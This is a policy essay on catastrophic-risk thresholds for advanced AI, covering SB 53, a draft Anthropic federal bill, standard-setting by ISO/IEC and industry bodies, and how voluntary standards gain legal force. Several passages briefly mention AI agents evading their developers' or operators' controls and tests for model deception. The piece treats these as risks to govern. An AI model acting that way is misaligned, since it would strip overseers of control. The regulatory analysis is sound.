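The best-known figure in American AI law is a severity threshold. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they assess and reduce such risks, but the threshold does not give California the power to block a model.

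In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft uses nearly the same figures for a different purpose. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

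| | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure does | Defines the risks that a large developer's framework must cover | Sets a condition for stopping a model |
| How close the danger must be | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Who acts | The developer | The Commerce Department, which must persuade a federal judge |

The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models* reports that developers would also have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

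Much of the anger among safety advocates was about the provisions around the figure. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports two main complaints from the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. He objected that the draft makes a model much harder to block and sets no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Others objected to the figure itself, charging that it lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026).

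Anthropic defended the proposal as a way to give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Bullock criticized the proposal but also called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done. There is also a case for requiring a judge's approval, since a power to halt products can be abused or used carelessly. Anthropic had itself faced sudden intervention when US export restrictions cut off access to two of its models from 12 June until the end of that month, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* After the criticism, Anthropic said the part of the proposal that would override state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

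The criticism that SB 53 puts a price on life is only partly fair. Dividing its dollar threshold by its casualty threshold gives $20 million per casualty, but casualties include injuries and meeting either threshold is enough, so nobody has to trade one against the other. A more serious problem is that the casualty threshold doesn't account for probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to kill 60 people, and another is certain to contribute to ten separate attacks that kill 40 people each. Expected deaths are 0.06 for the first model and 400 for the second, yet only the first could count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

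That omission does little damage in a disclosure law, where the worst result may be an unnecessary chapter in a company's framework. In a law about stopping models, officials and judges would need to know whether the chance of harm must be 1%, 10% or 50%. "Imminent" could also exclude the slow build-up of risk that worries many researchers. A model that made a pandemic more likely over the next five years, for example, might never pose an imminent danger. Business Today points out that none of the recent incidents with AI agents caused anything close to the damage described in the draft. To act on one of them, the government would have had to prove that something far worse was about to happen.

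A tier standard could still use the figure to mark where "severe" begins if it also set a yearly probability and specified whether the figure covers one incident or all incidents combined.

### Should benefits count?

People accept risks from cars and medicines because they get something in return, and AI has large potential benefits too. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, uses OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the UK economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

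An estimate of the benefits of all AI over a decade is of little use for assigning a tier to one model. Moving that model to a higher tier might delay its release by three months or restrict some of its uses in biology. The relevant benefit is what people would lose through that delay or restriction, which is usually much smaller.

Companies can also skew the comparison by using different baselines for harms and benefits. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion a year in benefits and $300 million in harm, but only $20 million of the benefits and $10 million of the harm would be new, because rivals' models already account for the rest. A fair comparison would use either the totals, a ratio of about 7 to 1, or the new amounts, a ratio of 2 to 1. A company that compared its total benefits with only the new harm would report a ratio of 200 to 1.

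Benefits are easiest to count when they reduce the same kind of harm that the model causes. If a model adds $40 million to ransomware damage but helps defenders prevent $60 million of it, total damage falls. Ziosi and colleagues describe a risk management principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it. Even then, large companies with security teams might get most of the protection while small ones suffer most of the attacks.

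Other comparisons are much harder. A model might speed up cancer research and slightly raise the chance of an engineered pandemic. The risk would extend to people other than the patients who benefit, many of them in countries that had no say in the release. The benefits are also fairly likely and gradual, while the harm is unlikely but could be irreversible. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty and with harms that are hard to measure. They mention alternatives, including a method from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures and looks for an option that does tolerably well in most. Nobody has tested these methods much on advanced AI.

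A workable compromise might be to adapt the British nuclear bands. No commercial benefit would justify releasing a model whose risk is above an upper limit, and a company would not have to justify releasing one whose risk is below a lower limit. Benefits would count only between the limits, where the company would have to show that a further safeguard would be too expensive or reduce the model's usefulness too much. This would prevent a company from using an optimistic forecast of medical breakthroughs to excuse an extreme risk, but someone would still have to choose the two limits.

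### Companies, experts, regulators, parliaments or the public?

Companies mostly choose their own risk limits for advanced AI. They can act quickly and are sometimes stricter than any law requires. OpenAI was free to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but an executive told British MPs that the company had scrapped the release because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

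Companies also have a structural reason to accept too much risk. One established method for setting a limit is to work out how much an organisation could lose without endangering its own stability. That is reasonable for a firm's own investments, but if a company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a quarter of it, and other people would bear the rest.

Expert committees can estimate how many deaths a proposed limit would allow and what it would cost to meet, but they are much less qualified to decide whether that many deaths is acceptable. A virologist's training doesn't help her weigh a farmer's safety against a drug company's research. Experts who work on AI may also value its benefits more than most people do.

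Regulators have the best record of setting risk limits in other industries. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, so manufacturers cannot compete by accepting more crashes. A regulator can apply one limit to every company, revise it without a new law and consider the total risk from all companies. But it depends on the industry for much of its information, and few people have voted on the limits it sets.

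Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide who should bear a risk, but they act slowly and tend to leave numbers unchanged for years. Behrens and Özcan observe that legislatures have often waited for a disaster before acting. The United States passed its main law on federal dam safety in 1978, after several dam failures, including the Teton Dam's in 1976.

Public deliberation could reveal, before a disaster happens, what risks people would accept. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that a British parliamentary committee on human rights has called for a public consultation on which uses of AI to ban. Consulting people about risk tiers would be harder, because their answers may depend on the wording. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year sounds smaller than a risk of about 1% over a century, although they are the same. A public panel would probably do better with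 concrete choices, such as whether to delay a useful model by six months to halve a particular risk.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the work among several of these groups. The committee lists missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in British safeguards. It concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to delay or prohibit a release. The public would also be entitled to know who set each limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it.

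This is close to how nuclear safety works, and it leaves value judgements to people voters can remove. But it also exposes ministers to pressure from an industry they want to attract. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, has objected that no single country can legislate for models developed mainly in the United States and China. He warns in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Britain could lose access to the best models if it forces developers to accept testing.

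His objection is strongest against a national limit on total risk, since a pandemic that began with a model released elsewhere would not stop at the British border. It is a weaker argument against having any limits, because Britain could still decide which models its hospitals and power companies may use. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, wants the G20 countries to agree on four "guardrails" for AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. None specifies how much risk is acceptable.

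## Who can write the standard, and can they keep up with the technology?

Once a government has decided how much risk to allow, somebody has to turn that limit into definitions and tests that companies can use. ISO and IEC have long experience with this kind of work, but they are slow. Government institutes and AI companies write faster, though politics can disrupt an institute's work and a company has a stake in the result.

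### How ISO and IEC write a standard

The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Each country takes part through its national standards body, such as DIN in Germany. The table shows the main steps under the two organisations' joint rules.

| Step | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Someone, often a national body, suggests a new standard and explains the need for it | Approval by two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and experts from at least five of them |
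| Working draft | Those experts write the text | Agreement within the group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, sometimes in several rounds | Consensus in the committee |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment, usually for 12 weeks | Approval by two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final vote | Members vote on the corrected text, unless the enquiry led to no technical changes | The same majorities as in the enquiry |
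| Publication and review | The standard goes on sale, and members review it at least every five years | A decision to keep, revise or withdraw it |

Consensus here means general agreement, without sustained opposition from any important group on important issues. It doesn't require unanimity, so a delegation that dislikes a proposed cyber threshold can't veto it alone. But the committee has to try to resolve the delegation's objections, which takes time.

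A draft can still fail with a large majority in favour. If all 45 participating members voted in an enquiry and nobody else did, 12 votes against would stop the draft, even with 33 in favour. Abstentions don't count, so if 20 of the 45 abstained, seven votes against would be enough. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that delegations from the Global South often abstain because they have too few people to follow the work.

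Companies cannot vote, but some large technology companies place experts on several national committees and can influence those countries' votes that way.

### Almost three years to reach an enquiry

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. The European standards for the AI Act have taken longer. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025) reports that a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC first met in June 2021 to start work on them. The European Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by 30 April 2025.

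One of the resulting drafts is prEN 18228, on risk management. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, lists the enquiry as due in February 2025. The draft went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months late and nearly three years after the Commission's request. In mid-2026 the entry listed 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date.

The standards bodies were only partly responsible for the delay. The EU did not publish the final AI Act until July 2024, so for more than a year after the request the experts were writing standards for a law that could still change. CEN and CENELEC also don't pay the experts.

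The remaining steps could cause further delay. Pouget and colleagues explain that countries often send conflicting comments during an enquiry, and the experts must find a compromise or reject some of the comments. A country whose comments they reject may later vote against the standard. Very negative comments can force a rewrite and a second enquiry. The experts can also drop the most controversial parts, which saves time but may leave part of the Commission's request unanswered. In a tier standard, the thresholds would probably be the controversial part.

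The European draft avoids that argument. Its 71 pages describe how to identify hazards, estimate risks and check the risk that remains. The draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable level, as Pouget and colleagues had expected. AI systems are too new and too varied for numerical limits like the safe amount of lead in food, which scientists can agree on because they have long experience with the products and can measure lead in a laboratory.

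The draft also doesn't fill the gap for advanced AI. The Commission's request covers systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves general-purpose models to the Code of Practice. The Commission may later request standards for other parts of the Act. Two formal projects come closer, but neither is a scale of risk tiers. IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards, has a project, P3419, on criteria for evaluating large language models, and ISO and IEC are adding terms for advanced AI to their vocabulary standard.

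### How far AI could move during the drafting

METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR measures it largely on software tasks. At that rate, the horizon would double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold, in the three years a committee takes to write a slow standard.

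| Time between versions | Doublings | Growth | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times | Just under two hours |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times | Four working days |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times | Two and a half working weeks |
| 36 months | 10 | 1,024 times | Half a working year |

The last row assumes that the current pace will continue for three years, which nobody can know. In early 2025, METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, and at that rate it would grow about 35-fold in three years. A thousandfold longer horizon also doesn't make a model a thousand times as dangerous. The ability to complete longer tasks may matter a great deal for a cyberattack with many steps, but much less for a biological attack if the attacker's main difficulty is getting materials.

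Even at the slower pace, a test that takes three years to approve would be out of date by the time it was published. Suppose a committee starts work when the best models can complete one-hour hacking tasks, and bases its threshold on such tasks. Long before publication, almost every new model would pass, so the test could not distinguish between them, as is already the case with Cybench.

A limit of $100 million a year in added harm would not go out of date in the same way. Apart from inflation, it would mean the same thing in 2029, even if assessors needed completely different tests to apply it.

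### What 50 standards experts thought

To study whether formal standards bodies can cope with advanced AI, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write standards, use them or work for rival organisations. They wanted this mix because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them. Most standard-setting happens in private, and no public dataset shows which companies adopt which standard.

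The interviewees respected the formal bodies' reputation and procedures, but they described four problems:

- **Adoption:** few companies use international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as a partial exception. Industry groups and government institutes publish similar documents, and companies feel overwhelmed by the choice.
- **Values:** standards committees are used to settling technical questions. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal to apply in Britain.
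- **Participation:** people paid by large technology companies can work on standards full-time, while many others can spare only a few hours a week. Some leading AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent.
- **Speed and complexity:** the technology changes faster than committees can agree. Newcomers who join partway through, often because of efforts to include more people, also reopen questions that were almost settled.

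ISO and IEC have faster procedures, such as allowing an outside organisation to write a specification and submit it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think that these routes are still too slow for AI, and that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get the standard it wants.

One option is to replace the formal standards bodies, as engineers did with the internet. ISO tried to write internet standards but had little success, because engineers backed newer groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. However, companies needed common internet standards to connect their networks. An AI model works without a safety standard, so companies have less reason to agree on a strict one unless someone pressures them.

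Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that formal bodies write general rules on "trailing-edge" matters, which experts already understand well, while faster organisations write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" matters, such as how to test the newest models. The two groups would need closer ties than they had at the time of the study. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has a formal link to the ISO and IEC committee on AI, but the committee's relations with government AI institutes appeared weak.

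### Does a study of bias apply to catastrophes?

The interviews were about bias in large language models, and Roberts and Ziosi don't claim that the results hold for every risk. But the problem of speed seems to apply at least as strongly to severe risks. Researchers had studied bias in simpler AI systems for years before language models arrived, whereas they have much less experience of testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

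Disagreement about values may be less of an obstacle. Countries define fair hiring differently, but all want to prevent a pandemic. They could probably agree on what counts as a severe biological attack, though less easily on how low its probability must be. A committee could let governments set that number and still do useful work.

Tests for severe risks may also have to be kept secret, which is rarely a problem with tests for bias. A committee can send a draft test for hiring bias to 45 countries with little danger, but not one that contains the difficult steps in making a pathogen. An organization outside the ordinary process, with secure facilities and staff with security clearances, has to write and store that part.

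The absence of leading AI companies would also matter more. Thousands of organisations can study bias in a model already on sale, but only a few companies can see how their most capable unreleased models behave. Without those companies, a committee would be guessing about the systems it most needs to cover. The study's recommendation therefore holds up well for severe risks, and secrecy gives formal bodies another reason to leave detailed tests to others.

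### Guidance from government institutes

NIST and CAISSI are obvious candidates for the detailed work. In October 2026 they published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent acts without instructions and gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISSI wrote them with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. A group of outside experts commented on them. The practices came out about five months after NIST held a workshop on the subject in May.

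CAISI can also draw on its own tests of unreleased models, and in July NIST started a programme that tests models on data hidden from developers. But the center has had an unstable year, and a tier standard needs a maintainer that will still be there for the next revision. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the center's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

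The UK AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. It covers the practices that companies most urgently need and how the institute will develop them with industry and others. It is a plan for writing guidance, and the institute would still have to add thresholds to produce a tier standard.

The institute's main weakness is that it tests technology built in other countries. Its access to new models depends on voluntary agreements. In the autumn, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since said that the institute is testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him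 as saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If the institute lost access for six months, it would have to write tests for models it had never seen.

In November 2026, Australia's government announced plans for its own mandatory AI Standards, which a new regulator would enforce with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute. Companies would have to respond to updated standards as the technology changes. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the announcement includes no thresholds for deciding which models the rules cover, so the hardest part still has to be drafted.

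### From Hassabis's proposal to an industry authority

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body that publishes technical reports. Roberts and Ziosi describe such groups as quicker than formal bodies and closer to the developers. But the Forum is an association of companies, and it doesn't decide whether their models are safe.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

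Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes that the new body choose benchmarks and call a model "Frontier-class" if it scores above certain thresholds. Developers would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. It would update the tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and eventually write its own secret tests. Once the assessment had proved reliable, models would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States.

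A quarterly schedule would keep the tests much more up to date with the technology than a formal standard could. However, the proposal only covers whether a model is capable enough to need an assessment and whether it passes. A tier standard would also have to specify which safeguards a model needs at each level between harmless and unacceptable.

Other industry leaders praised the idea, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

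The White House drafted an executive order on a public-private body, but the effort stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

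Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight. The group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether it should also test models itself, which might duplicate CAISSI's work. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

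On 29 September, the three companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, along with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six companies will meet regularly to set standards, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Without a common standard, auditors hired in December may have to assess each company against standards it wrote itself.

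### Who pays, and who is left out

Hassabis argues that the body needs industry money because it would have to hire excellent researchers and run large tests. A government institute that pays civil service salaries could struggle to do either. But the money would come from the companies whose products the body would judge.

FINRA's record suggests that an industry self-regulator may enforce its rules weakly. In the year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it, according to an analysis by the consulting firm SLCG that Kahn cites. A former head of enforcement has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. The companies' current plan lacks even the government supervisor that FINRA has.

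The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares company funding to the way banks paid agencies to rate their investments before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that only money from outside the industry fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", while companies fund shared testing equipment and software. This seems a good rule for tiers, because a funder has much more to gain from a convenient threshold than from better testing equipment. It would not remove every conflict of interest. The working group's possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the head of METR, according to 李. Some of the people on the list had not yet heard from the group, but if Barnes took the role, she would be advising a body that certifies auditors while running an organisation that assesses the same companies.

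Rivals have a different complaint, that they could end up bound by rules their competitors wrote. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably be outside the first round of assessments, but they could come under the authority's rules later if their models became capable enough.

Those rules could unintentionally shut out developers of open models. Suppose the standard required every developer to monitor how people use its model. OpenAI could comply, but a company that publishes its model's weights could not, because people can run the model on their own computers. The requirement might be justified, since users can also remove an open model's safeguards, or it might just protect companies that sell access online. A fairer rule would limit the harm that remains after safeguards and let developers of open models show that they meet the limit in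 another way, such as by removing dangerous knowledge during training. If no model with published weights could meet the limit, the standard would then exclude these models because of their risk rather than their developers' business model.

Hassabis wants open-source representatives on the board and would exempt models below the frontier. The exemption would spare most start-ups, but a small company with one very capable model would still face the full cost. If an assessment cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of yearly revenue at a company that earned $10 billion and 10% at one that earned $50 million. Charging by revenue would solve that problem fairly easily.

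Foreign governments are harder to satisfy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Europe and Asia will probably be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. ISO and IEC have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, as the table shows.

| Writer | Pace | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | 18 to 36 months | National bodies, sales of standards and the experts' employers | Too slow for detailed tests |
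| NIST and CAISSI | About five months from workshop to guidance in 2026 | US government | Depends on the politics of one administration |
| UK AI Security Institute | Frequent publications on methods | British government | Needs access to foreign companies' models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Faster than formal bodies | Member companies | Members write guidance for themselves |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Perhaps quarterly, if it follows Hassabis | Probably the companies | No government oversight, and some rivals absent |

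### A standard in layers

No organisation in the table could write the whole standard well, but several could share the work if each wrote the part that suits its pace. The ransomware example shows how the layers might fit together.

| Layer | What it contains | Who writes it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | The high tier starts at $100 million a year of added harm | Governments | Rarely, after public debate |
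| Main standard | What "added harm" means, who tests a model and when, what they must record | ISO and IEC | At the five-year review, or earlier if necessary |
| Test annex | The simulated network, the tools and number of attempts, and the success rate that corresponds to the limit | A specialist body with secure facilities | Every quarter, or sooner after a trigger |

Formal standards can already connect the layers through references to other documents. A dated reference applies only to that edition, while an undated one applies to the latest edition, as prEN 18228 explains. The main standard could therefore refer to "the cyber test annex" without a date. Each new version would then take effect when the specialist body published it, without another vote by 45 countries.

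Under this arrangement, the specialist body could move a model into another tier by changing the test, so it should have to show that each new test keeps the threshold in the same place. It could do this by running the old and new tests on the same models. Suppose three models score 25%, 40% and 60% on the old test and 5%, 15% and 35% on a harder new one. If the old threshold was 40%, the new one should be 15%. A reliable comparison would need more than three models, and the body would have to run it before companies retire the models close to the threshold.

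Sometimes the threshold itself has to change, for example because criminals attempt more ransomware attacks. The specialist body should publish that change separately from any new test, along with the risk model that supports it, so that outsiders can see whether the test or the underlying risk has changed.

A fixed calendar would miss sudden changes, so the standard should also list events that force an early revision:

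- A leading model scores above a set level, such as 80%, on a test in the annex.
- Two accredited laboratories put the same model in different tiers.
- Someone finds a technique that makes many existing models more capable or defeats a common safeguard.
- A serious incident involves an ability that the annex doesn't test.
- A government institute reports a new threat, if necessary without revealing the classified details.

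Anyone could report such an event, including a company or an outside researcher. A company should not be able to decide the outcome, especially when its own model is close to the boundary. It would also make sense to let the specialist body tighten a test immediately, subject to confirmation by a wider group within six months, but to require that group's approval before the body loosens one. Too many emergency changes would make the standard hard to follow, and the need for confirmation should discourage careless ones.

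### Is it too early?

One objection to starting now is that nobody knows enough. The Council on Foreign Relations article accepts that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Tests become too easy, results often omit any statement of uncertainty, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the model changes. Under the ISO and IEC definition, standards should be based on consolidated results, which much of this field lacks. A bad threshold could also be hard to remove once companies have built their procedures around it, as the Common Criteria countries found with their old assurance levels.

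The same article still treats these problems as something the standard should be designed to handle, not as reasons to delay it. The signatories of the White House accord expect to have internal standards by the end of January, and the longer a formal standard takes, the more time companies have to establish those as accepted practice and later defend them on that basis. If a formal committee waited three years for the science to settle and then took three years to write the standard, the first edition would appear in about 2032.

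The objection is much stronger for some parts of the standard than for others. Experts know too little to fix a biological threshold for five years, because they have no agreed tests for several stages of an attack. But they can already define "uplift", require companies to report how many attempts a model had at a test, and specify who must be told about an incident. These rules don't require knowing exactly how dangerous a model is, and they would produce the comparable results experts need to choose thresholds later.

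A first edition could still include provisional thresholds, each with a review date about a year away. The rules would have to cover what happens if members can't agree on a replacement by then. If the old threshold lapsed, a company that wanted no threshold could get its way by blocking agreement. If the old threshold stayed in force, it would become outdated and put nearly every new model in the high tier, so companies would have a good reason to help write a better one.

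## How does a voluntary standard gain legal force?

A company can ignore a voluntary tier standard without breaking any law. But lawmakers, courts and government buyers can attach consequences to it without writing tiers of their own.

| Mechanism | How it works | What happens to a developer that ignores the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in legislation | A law or regulation makes the standard compulsory | It breaks the law |
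| Presumption of conformity | Authorities presume that whoever follows the standard meets the law | It has to prove in another way that it complies |
| Legal defence | A statute protects those who followed the standard from some claims | It loses the protection |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Courts look at the standard when they decide whether a company was careless | It gives anyone who sues it an argument |
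| Procurement condition | A government buys only products that meet the standard | It loses those sales |
| Trade law | WTO members must base technical regulations on relevant international standards | Nothing directly, but more countries may turn the standard into law |

### What each mechanism can do

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Under government guidance on the act, the bodies that produce these standards should be open, balance different interests and hear appeals. A tier standard from ISO and IEC would probably qualify, but one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote among themselves might not.

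Legislators can reward companies that follow a voluntary standard by giving them a legal defence. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business sued over stolen data can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO's. A similar Texas law for AI, in force since January 2026, protects some companies that discover their own violation and otherwise substantially comply with NIST's risk guidance for generative AI. But the value of such a defence depends on the standard, and NIST's guidance sets no danger thresholds of its own.

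Courts can also use a standard that no statute mentions. Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. If a respected tier standard required monitoring for such models and the developer had none, the hospital could present this failure as evidence of carelessness. The hospital would still have to show that monitoring would probably have stopped the attack, which is hard if the criminals could have switched to another model. If a statute had made the standard compulsory, many American courts would treat the violation itself as negligence.

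Following the standard wouldn't guarantee a win in court either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied one. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Hand later proposed a test that closely fits expected-harm tiers, under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. With its safeguard, the model in the ransomware case added $40 million of harm a year, well below the $100 million threshold. If another safeguard would cost $2 million a year and prevent $10 million of that harm, a developer who left it out would still comply with the standard but would fail Hand's test.

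Senators have discussed a federal law requiring AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A tier standard would give the secretary and developers something to compare those steps with.

Government purchasing can give a standard force faster than legislation or lawsuits, as it did for Common Criteria, but it needs working tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a federal blueprint and objected that its procurement gate relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. A government that introduced such a gate today would have to turn away nearly every model or accept weak evidence.

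### Trade law and its exceptions

The WTO rule gives international standards some influence over governments. In 2002, Peru won a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species. Peru won because the EU had not based its regulation on an international food standard that allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". A country whose AI tiers differed from an international standard could face a similar complaint.

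A government may depart from the standard if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and the agreement lists safety and national security among those aims. For example, if an international tier standard allowed a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, a government that had set its limit at 1 in 100,000 could argue that the standard would not achieve its aim. If a government follows the standard for such an aim, the WTO presumes that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

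The rule leaves a large gap for AI because it covers goods, and a company that sells access to a model over the internet is probably providing a service. WTO law on services gives international standards much less weight. Trade law therefore makes a common AI standard more attractive to governments but doesn't force many of them to adopt it.

### How a European standard becomes harmonised

The EU has the most developed system for giving a voluntary standard legal effect. The European Commission must request the standard, CEN-CENELEC must approve it, and the Commission must check that it fulfils the request and publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Consultants who work for the Commission comment on drafts. The standard becomes "harmonised" only when the reference is published, and following it creates a presumption of conformity only from that point.

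Authorities can still rebut the presumption with evidence that a particular system breaks the law. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its reference. If the standards bodies deliver nothing suitable, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. A developer that does not follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

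The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder had bought crushed rock containing pyrite, which cracked the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The court ruled that it could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock because the standard was part of EU law. In 2024 the court went further in a case where two non-profit groups wanted free copies of toy safety standards. It ruled that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed the commercial interests of the standards bodies that sell the standards.

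These rulings make private standards more accountable, but they are hard to reconcile with secret test questions. A developer whose model failed a secret biology test might well argue in court that it had no access to the rule it broke.

### The Code of Practice

The EU AI Act provided for a code of practice as a stopgap because its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, long before any harmonised standard could cover them. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups from the end of September 2024. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others could comment on three drafts, and model developers had separate workshops with the experts. The final text was published on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

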